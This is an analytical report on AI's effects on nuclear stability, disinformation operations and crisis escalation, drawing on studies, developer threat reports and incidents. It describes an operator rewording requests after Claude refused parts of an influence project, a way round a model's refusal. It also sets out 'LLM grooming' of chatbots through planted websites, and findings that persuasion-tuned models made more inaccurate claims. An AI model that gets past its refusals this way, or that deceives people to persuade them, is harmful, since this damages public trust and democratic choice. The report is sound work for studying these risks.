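The government that owns the submarines does not know whether the right figure is 50% or 90%. A rival that could find them would probably keep quiet so that the government did not change how it operates them, and a rival that could not might let others think it could. A cautious government may therefore plan for the worse figure even if nobody has the capability.

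One response is to build more weapons. If each submarine had a 90% chance of being lost, the state in the example would need 27 at sea, instead of four, to bring the chance of losing them all back to about 6%. Few states could afford that, so they might build more missiles or new kinds of weapon instead. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI thinks that concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. China probably also has reasons unrelated to AI.

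The more dangerous response is to launch early under "use or lose" pressure. This makes sense only if a leader already thinks an attack is likely, because launching first would provoke retaliation. Fear of better surveillance is therefore most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders may also receive mistaken warnings.

### When conventional and nuclear forces overlap

Like early-warning satellites, some missile launchers serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that James Acton called entanglement in a 2018 article. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. An army that used AI to hunt down Iskanders in a conventional war might destroy some that carried nuclear weapons, and Russia might conclude that its nuclear forces were the real target.

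AI makes this problem worse if it makes conventional attacks more effective, or if either side believes it does. A few inaccurate strikes on shared launchers or radars are unlikely to disarm anyone, but a fast and accurate campaign against them could look like the start of a nuclear first strike.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence about how a state reacts to attacks on its nuclear forces. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drone attacks among the aerial attacks that could justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. Attacks on parts of a large nuclear force do not automatically lead to nuclear war, although Russia might have reacted differently if it had feared losing the whole force.

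### Why small arsenals are more exposed

An attack that destroys 95% of a force of 1,000 weapons leaves 50, enough to devastate the attacker's country, while an equally effective attack on a force of 40 leaves two, which missile defences might stop. SIPRI says AI-aided surveillance could put at risk the smaller, less varied forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan. A state with land-based missiles, bombers and submarines is safer, because an attacker needs a different way to find and destroy each kind.

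India and China, two of these smaller powers, have typically kept warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. This makes them slower to launch and gives them more time to discover a mistake. But a government that fears surveillance may load its missiles and keep them ready, which would protect it better against a surprise attack but make it more likely to launch because of a false alarm.

### The case that AI could make nuclear forces more stable

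The most promising use of AI is reducing false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. These tasks suit machine learning well because past launches supply real examples, physics limits what a missile can do, and the tasks don't require guessing what a foreign leader intends.

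Better warning could also give leaders more time. If a president has ten minutes between the first detection and the last moment to respond, and officers spend four of them checking the warning, six remain for the decision. If AI cuts the checking to one minute, the president has nine. But the gain disappears if the armed forces start to expect a decision within six minutes anyway. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that slow human channels, such as diplomatic calls, give rivals a chance to calm down.

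Better warning would not help every state equally. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it is less valuable against a rival with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. A state that fears a surprise attack may use better software to catch more possible attacks rather than to reduce false alarms. The same detector can do either, depending on how much evidence its operators require before it sounds an alarm.

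Other uses carry little risk because they don't require a machine to judge whether a nuclear war has begun. AI can help predict when equipment will fail, keep track of nuclear components and search for weaknesses in a state's own command networks. Long also thinks that AI-aided image analysis may help prevent targeting errors like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

In a 2024 article, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Scharre and Depp also see modest progress in nuclear-armed states'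 pledges to keep launch decisions in human hands.

If they are right, American nuclear command is changing more slowly than the conventional forces around it. The slower pace lowers the immediate risk of an AI error inside the warning system, but it also delays the benefits of better warning. Meanwhile, AI continues to spread through the intelligence and targeting systems that could mislead a president or threaten a rival's missiles.

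Horowitz has suggested that the optimists and the pessimists may each be right at different stages in the technology's life. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he discussed how time, uncertainty and confidence in a capability shape its effect on stability. A new surveillance system may be most frightening before anyone knows how well it works. A warning system could become dangerous much later, if its operators stop checking it after years without an error.

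## How AI changes the production and persuasive power of disinformation

A faulty warning or a bad recommendation can do great harm by misleading a few officials, but an influence operation usually has to reach and convince far more people, and it can fail at several stages. AI has made some of these stages much cheaper but barely changed others.

| Stage | What the operators need | What AI changes |
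|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images and video that serve their aims | A few people can do the work of a newsroom, in many languages |
| Accounts | Profiles that pass for real people | Software supplies faces and biographies and keeps the accounts busy |
| Targeting | Knowledge of whom to address, and how | Voter data is easier to sort, but tailored arguments persuade only slightly better |
| Distribution | An audience that sees the material | Little: operators still need popular accounts or outlets |
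| Belief | People who find the material convincing | A conversation with a chatbot persuades more than a fixed message |
| Action | People who then vote, donate or protest differently | AI raised small donations in one experiment, but its effect on election results is unknown |

### Cheaper content

At its height during the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, or about two and a half each, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A more recent network of about 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a single account with the company's Claude model was behind all of them, and investigators traced the account to a French advertising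 agency.

The clearest measurement of what AI adds to disinformation comes from a study of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. They then used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, and revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes on its instructions. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles from before and after the switch.

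The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even when compared with its busier months rather than the quiet weeks just before the change. The site also covered a wider range of topics. The operators had previously relied on sources that already had the slant they wanted, but with the model they could add that slant to a report from Fox News. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

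Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The rewritten news mostly served to disguise a dozen or so invented stories. One was about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media. AI made the fake newspaper look more active, but the study does not show that it made the yacht story more believable.

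AI can also disguise repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this effect by posting the same message from many accounts, but identical posts are easy to find. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens when a language model rewords the message for each account.

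### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

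Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, which moved agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A chat with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained.

The experiments give less support to two common fears: that models will become irresistible as they grow larger, and that AI will exploit personal data to persuade people. The researchers estimate that using ten times more computing power in training adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Using information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points on average.

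A small model can be nearly as persuasive as a large one. Researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and this raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Open models are attractive to propagandists because no developer can close their account. But the model that chose between the drafts was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that a propagandist could get the same result with only a laptop.

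The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checking software rated 81% of claims across all the models as accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts to persuade, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

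The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled debaters in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

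| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than human debaters because it produced more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

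Participants were poor at detecting false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A propagandist therefore faces almost no penalty if the model lies, though telling it to lie may bring no benefit.

The chat rules may have exaggerated AI's lead, because nobody could paste in text and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A person with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The canvassers might also do better face to face.

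In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI can therefore affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, though giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote.

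Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

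### The shortage of willing listeners

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. The 2026 conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts the opinions of people who talk to it by 10 points, but only 1% of the population talks to it. The population's average opinion then moves by 0.1 points (0.01 × 10). If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.015 points remain ten months later.

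The campaign would need to talk with 10% of the population to move the average by a full point. In a country with 50 million adults, that means 5 million conversations, or about 1.2 million hours at 14 minutes each. Human canvassers would need nearly 600 working years to hold them. AI removes the need for canvassers, but members of the public would still have to spend 1.2 million hours in these conversations.

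An average can miss important effects on the people a campaign might target, such as voters in a closely contested constituency or a small group it wants to provoke. Repeated conversations might also make an effect last longer, and Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing this.

Operators can also get people to listen by impersonating someone those people trust. Anthropic describes an operation that cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The 2026 experiments paired strangers, so they may understate the danger of a message that seems to come from a friend.

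### Coordinated AI personas

Another way to get attention is to join communities where people already talk. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that would do this with little human supervision. Older bot networks repeat similar messages on a schedule, which makes them cheap to run but easy to recognise. Each persona in a swarm would have its own history and style, and would adapt its messages to the replies it received.

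An operator who controls many accounts would use them to make an opinion look more popular than it is. When twenty neighbours independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is good evidence that it is right, or at least widely held. Agreement among twenty accounts run by one operator is evidence only of what the operator wants people to think, and a reader who cannot tell the difference will give it far too much weight.

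Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm by five features. Parts of most of them have appeared in the operations that Anthropic describes:

| Feature of a swarm | Closest documented example |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | A Turkish firm's platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about 1,000 fake accounts and made each look established before using it |
| Shared goals with varied wording | The French agency's network rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences |
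| Instant adaptation to people's reactions | Only partial: the Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked likes and views |
| Little human oversight | Only partial: software wrote articles in bulk, but people directed the operations |
| Use of several platforms | The French agency combined fake news sites with accounts on X |

None of these operations was a full swarm. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of one another, the kind of synchronized posting that exposed older bot networks. But the lack of documented swarms is only weak evidence that none exist, because a good one would be hard to detect.

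Even a large network may have little effect. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of such human-run campaigns. That would make less difference if the 2016 operation failed mainly because most users had no interest in its posts, rather than because it was expensive and slow.

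### Planting claims where chatbots will find them

Propagandists can also try to reach people through chatbots. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Campaign groups in both parties already study what chatbots say about candidates and how to influence it.

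The best-known suspected attempt to feed propaganda to AI models is the Pravda network, about 150 websites unconnected to the newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites write nothing themselves and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They attract few human readers, and The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites might be intended for the software that collects text for AI models. They call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

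Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers if a developer includes it in the data used to train the next model, or if the chatbot finds it in a web search while answering a question. A developer can quickly block a site from the chatbot's search results but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about 34% of the time and gave no answer about 18% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so readers cannot tell whether a few chatbots account for most of the failures.

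Another test found a much lower rate. Researchers put known Kremlin-linked claims to four popular chatbots, and 5% of the answers repeated them. About 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, mostly with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. NewsGuard tested versions of the same four chatbots and six others, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Neither test shows how often ordinary users get answers that repeat such claims.

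Those researchers blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot asked about an obscure rumour may find only the sites that spread it, whether or not anyone planted it for machines to read. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) points out that propagandists can still exploit such gaps deliberately.

NewsGuard's test cannot show whether the Pravda sites caused the chatbots' errors. The network copies its material from other sources, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have found the original elsewhere. A better test would compare chatbots' responses to claims that appear only on the network's sites with their responses to similar claims that have never appeared online.

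### What AI developers have caught

AI companies can observe propagandists using their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 rule-breaking networks by October 2025, though that count includes scams and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese-origin accounts that wrote posts against American data centres, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian-origin accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel.

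Most of these operations seem to have struggled to find an audience. In May 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the operations OpenAI had found did not reach large audiences, and that some of their few genuine replies came from people calling them fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the popularity of the posting accounts probably increased engagement more than AI-generated content did.

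Anthropic found the same pattern in operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that broadcast daily on FM. The station already had listeners, so the operator needed AI only to write the scripts.

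A model's refusals can slow an operation but may not stop it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several companies' models. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian project, the operator reworded the requests and continued.

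The developers' record probably understates the success of AI-assisted propaganda. They see only their own services, and they may catch careless operators more often than skilled ones. They also close some accounts before an operation can build an audience.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, according to Schroeder and colleagues. This does not show that they changed any votes.

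In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the most visible AI fakes were in openly sponsored ads rather than on secret foreign accounts. The Wesleyan Media Project found that Republican candidates and groups were behind 80% of the AI-generated ads it had tracked by early October (*We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Salon, 2026). By the campaign's last weekend, the project had counted nearly 300 ads and over $187 million in spending, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

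These ads ranged from retouched pictures to invented scenes. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that one ad fabricated a scene of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading aloud posts he had written years earlier, and carried a small "AI generated" label. A later ad showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

Talarico won his race, and so did Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat whom another AI ad showed laughing at cards celebrating the 9/11 attacks. The ads may still have reduced their support, because a candidate who would otherwise have won by five points can lose two and still win. Measuring the effect would require comparing voters who saw an ad with similar voters who didn't, and the early reports on the election contain no such comparison.

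Fake accounts were common but may have had few readers. *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, judged one in nine of about 274,000 posts on six campaigns to be inauthentic. But real users accounted for 99.8% of all views on X. Cyabra also found that people ran some of the fake profiles by hand, so the one-in-nine figure does not measure AI's contribution.

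Foreign operations had similar trouble. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from one another, CNA reports. Experts told CNA that some operations may be discovered only later, and that the harm to trust may be greater than the harm to any one result.

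## How false information could push a crisis towards war

A hoaxer in a military crisis may need to deceive only one official for a few minutes. On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. The impostor used no AI, but Pakistan put its air force on high alert.

### Three paths to a military act

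A false item can lead to a military act in three ways:

- **Directly to a leader or adviser.** Someone with authority sees or hears the false item, believes it and acts on it.
- **Through public anger.** People believe a false report of an atrocity or a defeat and demand retaliation. Their leader may know better but find it politically costly to hold back.
- **Through open sources.** Analysts gather social media posts, news and commercial satellite images, often with AI tools. A false item can then enter an intelligence report and reach a commander who never sees the original.

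Dumbacher (2025) writes in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that American officials who receive warning of an attack would check it against both classified and public information, including foreign news and social media. A fake made for the public could therefore seem to confirm a false warning from a faulty sensor. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and missiles can't be recalled in flight.

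### The argument that AI raises nuclear risk

In March 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* in an issue on disinformation. Lin, of Stanford University, argues that many more groups can now try to corrupt the information that governments rely on, because language models cheaply produce huge amounts of text, and increasingly images and video, and take little expertise to use.

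*How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) reprints passages arguing that AI can tailor false content to the weaknesses of particular people and institutions. It can also overload analysts, who have to treat every plausible false lead as potentially meaningful. Decision-makers then have less time, and people in a hurry rely more on their biases.

An adversary can overload a team with fake reports so that it misses genuine ones, even if the fakes persuade nobody. Suppose a team can check 100 reports an hour and receives 80, all of them genuine. If an adversary adds 320 convincing fakes, the team can check only a quarter of what arrives, so it checks about 20 of the genuine reports and misses the other 60. Good sorting software would reduce the damage if it could identify which reports deserved attention.

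Intelligence analysts have too much material even before an adversary adds false information. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026) argues that American intelligence now collects so much that the volume threatens the quality of decisions. Handling a false item takes at least as much work as handling a true one, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). The same article describes AI-generated accounts that pose as open-source analysts or journalists.

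There is strong evidence for Lin's starting point, that AI has made false content cheaper to produce. The evidence that tailoring this content to its target makes it more persuasive is weaker. In large experiments, personal information added little to chatbots' persuasiveness, although a forger who knows one official's habits might gain more than those averages suggest. Lin also claims that synthetic content often shapes early assessments more than traditional intelligence does, but for nuclear crises this is conjecture. None of the cases below shows an AI-made fake outweighing classified intelligence.

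Lin also describes three scenarios: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Because they are hypothetical, they can show how events might fit together but not how likely those events are. Lin himself writes of "a significant possibility" that AI will raise the risk (quoted in Drollette, 2026, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*).

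### The hoax call of 2008

The 2008 hoax call to President Asif Ali Zardari is the clearest case of a falsehood leading directly to a military act. *Pakistan on full military alert after hoax call* (Cockburn, 2008) reports that Pakistan's military believed India might be about to attack. Pakistan scrambled fighter jets and urged Western governments to restrain India, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The alarm lasted nearly 24 hours, according to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story.

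The caller also tried to reach the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but her officials' checks stopped him, RFE/RL reports. According to Dawn, Pakistan's information minister insisted that staff had verified the call to Zardari under an established procedure, which would mean that the procedure itself failed.

Rice telephoned the real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, in the middle of the night, and he told her that he had made no such call. But on 1 December an official in his ministry mistakenly told American diplomats that he had, which briefly supported the hoax caller's lie to Pakistan. India's national security adviser contradicted the official the same day, and she corrected her account two days later. The American ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari rang and assumed that a call had taken place.

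Pakistani investigators later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who was using a mobile phone from prison, according to Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*. They said he also called Pakistan's army chief and wanted to raise tension between the two countries. If so, he was attempting catalytic escalation.

"Brink of war" may be too strong. Pakistan's steps were defensive, and India's foreign secretary told the Americans that India was not mobilising. The greater danger was that India might take the Pakistani alert as preparation for an attack and respond with an alert of its own.

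A hoaxer today could clone the minister's voice. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* describes an attempt to use an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to extract information from his counterparts. AI lets people who can't mimic a voice themselves attempt such a call, but checking by calling back on a known number exposes a cloned voice as easily as a human impostor.

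### A minister answers a fake headline

In December 2016, the website AWD News claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) reports that Israel's defence ministry called the story entirely false. The site had attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the post.

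Asif's reply was a tweet, not an order to a military unit, so this was much less serious than the 2008 incident. But a crude written fake, made without modern AI, fooled a senior official of a nuclear-armed state. More realistic fakes may matter most against officials who are more careful than he was.

A quick search can fail to expose a fake. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* describes a false story that the United States had moved its nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. A Google search for "Romania nuclear weapons" would have shown the false story first, above the articles debunking it.

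### Fakes aimed at soldiers and the public

A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Zelensky quickly denied it, and Ukrainian forces kept fighting. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) observes that nearly any party to a war can now make realistic fake recordings of its opponent's leaders. But a brigade that receives a surprising order can check it with its headquarters.

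Civilians have fewer ways to check whether information is true. Dumbacher notes that in 2023 another deepfake persuaded people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test of public anger, because both countries have nuclear weapons and false claims spread on both sides. A deepfake showed the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Users had shared it on X nearly 700,000 times by 9 May, according to Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025). Large Indian outlets, including NDTV, reported the admission as real. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* found that some later deleted their stories.

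According to *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025), the forensic expert Hany Farid confirmed that the video, which showed a Pakistani general admitting the losses, was a deepfake. The voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements. A deepfake from the same days, in which Donald Trump seemed to promise to "destroy Pakistan", had little effect because Indian fact-checkers quickly exposed it. The general's supposed admission was also more believable than Trump's supposed promise, because air forces do lose aircraft in battle.

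Much of the other false material required no AI. *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* describes video-game scenes and footage from Ukraine that people passed off as the new conflict, alongside doctored AI images. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) reproduces a post by The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian media channel, that urged readers to spread any news damaging to Pakistan, "true or false". A fact-check has little effect on people who don't care whether the story they share is true.

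This evidence shows that fakes reached a large audience in a conflict between nuclear powers, but not that they influenced military decisions. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, only two days after the deepfake of the general circulated, so public anger did not stop them from ending the fighting. False reports of victory might even have helped, because a public that believes it has won may be more willing to accept a ceasefire.

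### When a government invents the threat

In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive mixed with radioactive material, and blame Russia for it. There was never any evidence for this, according to *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022). Russia's defence ministry said its forces were preparing to operate in radioactive contamination. Western leaders rejected the claim but feared that Russia was creating a pretext for its own escalation (Hennigan, 2022).

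Western governments became more worried when they recognised the claim as false, because they saw the lie as a possible sign of what Russia would do next. Better fact-checking would therefore not have removed their fear.

Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin's 2026 issue that Putin wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), she believes the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. Putin's intentions are hard to verify, and he did not use a nuclear weapon. Drollette writes that the campaign included deepfakes, but Russia did not need AI to make its central accusation, which it spread through official statements and state media. The case therefore offers little support for Lin's scenarios, in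 which AI-made content misleads governments.

### The burning aircraft carrier

AI fakes were much more common in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) counted over 5,000 Community Notes (user-written corrections on X) that mentioned AI-generated content in the war's first weeks. Their share of all notes had risen from 1.5% around the 2024 American election to 7–8%. These figures measure accusations rather than confirmed fakes, and the search terms included "bot", which people also use for fake accounts.

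On 16 March, President Trump said that he had seen footage of the carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* apparently burning and had called a general, who told him that nobody had fired at it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). Trump blamed AI, but PolitiFact (2026) found that one video of a supposed attack on the ship dated from June 2025 and may have come from a video game.

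If Trump's account is accurate, the fake reached the person with sole authority over American nuclear weapons, and one phone call corrected it. An American president can easily check the condition of an American warship. A video of Iranian missile preparations would have been harder to verify, because he could not have called an Iranian general to ask whether it was real.

Brookings suggests that Iran used false footage to exaggerate the damage it had done and weaken American public support for the war. Public pressure can push a leader towards withdrawal as well as retaliation, but news of a burning carrier could easily have made Americans want to retaliate.

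### Planted evidence and military analysis

War on the Rocks reports that American military planners increasingly rely on social media and online news, and warns that AI could create satellite images of deployments that never happened. During the war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, published an altered Google Earth image to claim that Iran had damaged an American base in Bahrain. According to the British organisation FACT, security concerns had led two satellite companies, Vantor and Planet Labs, to limit some of the images they published. Those limits may protect troops, but they leave outsiders with fewer genuine images to compare with a forgery.

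The United States could check its own base, but a neighbouring government without its own satellites would have found that harder and might have misjudged how the war was going. The episode shows that a state-linked outlet was willing to publish forged evidence of this kind, but it does not establish whether any military analyst believed it.

A forger can also create false agreement between sources, as networks of fake accounts do. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* calls this "synthetic plurality". If one person fabricated a satellite image, three eyewitness accounts and a local news report of the same missile movement, a software summary may not reveal that all five came from the same person.

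In the Chinese ship episode, commanders acted on a report that contained a chatbot's false claim, which nobody had planted. A deliberate falsehood could reach commanders in the same way. It would be harder to catch, because an analyst looking for supporting evidence might find other evidence the forger had planted.

### How much do private channels and sensors help?

Sceptics can point out that governments have diplomats, spies and classified sensors, and that no known fake has caused a war. A false alarm in Hawaii gives them some support. In January 2018, a state agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Many people were terrified, but the American military could see from its own sensors that there was no missile. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* argues that deepfakes planted during such a scare could have disastrous consequences.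 Deepfakes would probably have increased the panic in Hawaii, but they could not have changed the military's sensor readings.

Sensors protect best against false claims about things they can measure. Satellites can detect a launch but not whether a foreign leader meant it as a test. In Dumbacher's more worrying example, an American leader sees a deepfake and then mistakes a real Russian missile test for the beginning of an attack. The sensors would be working correctly, but their data would seem to support the fake.

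Private channels can fail too. The 2008 hoax arrived through what seemed to be one, and the American inquiry that followed produced a false confirmation. Rice learned the truth by calling Mukherjee, but Pakistani forces were already on alert. In a crisis that lasts days, such a delay may do little harm. But a leader with six minutes to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrive could run out of time while an aide is still trying to reach the other capital.

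A state can reduce this danger by waiting. Dumbacher points out that American policy lets the president delay a decision until after a nuclear weapon has struck, and that the country could still retaliate. She concludes that accuracy should come before speed. A state with a small or exposed arsenal is less able to follow that advice.

The fact that no fake has caused a war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If ten crises involved serious fakes and none led to war, the chance of war in each could still be as high as 26%, because ten crises at that rate would all end peacefully about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The real chance is probably much lower, since in most of these cases no military unit is known to have acted on the fake. But convincing AI fakes have existed for only a few years and have so far circulated in few crises between nuclear powers.

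### Real events that people call fake

People who have learned to distrust recordings can also reject genuine ones. This gives liars an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". During the war with Iran, President Trump said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist. But Reuters had verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra that showed Iranian boats loaded with explosives, according to StratNews Global's *Trump alleges Iran used AI as disinformation weapon*. A commander who accepted Trump's claim could have underestimated a real threat to ships.

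AI tools also make such mistakes. Brookings reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, labelled videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes and fuelled rumours about where he was. Some open-source investigators used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images.

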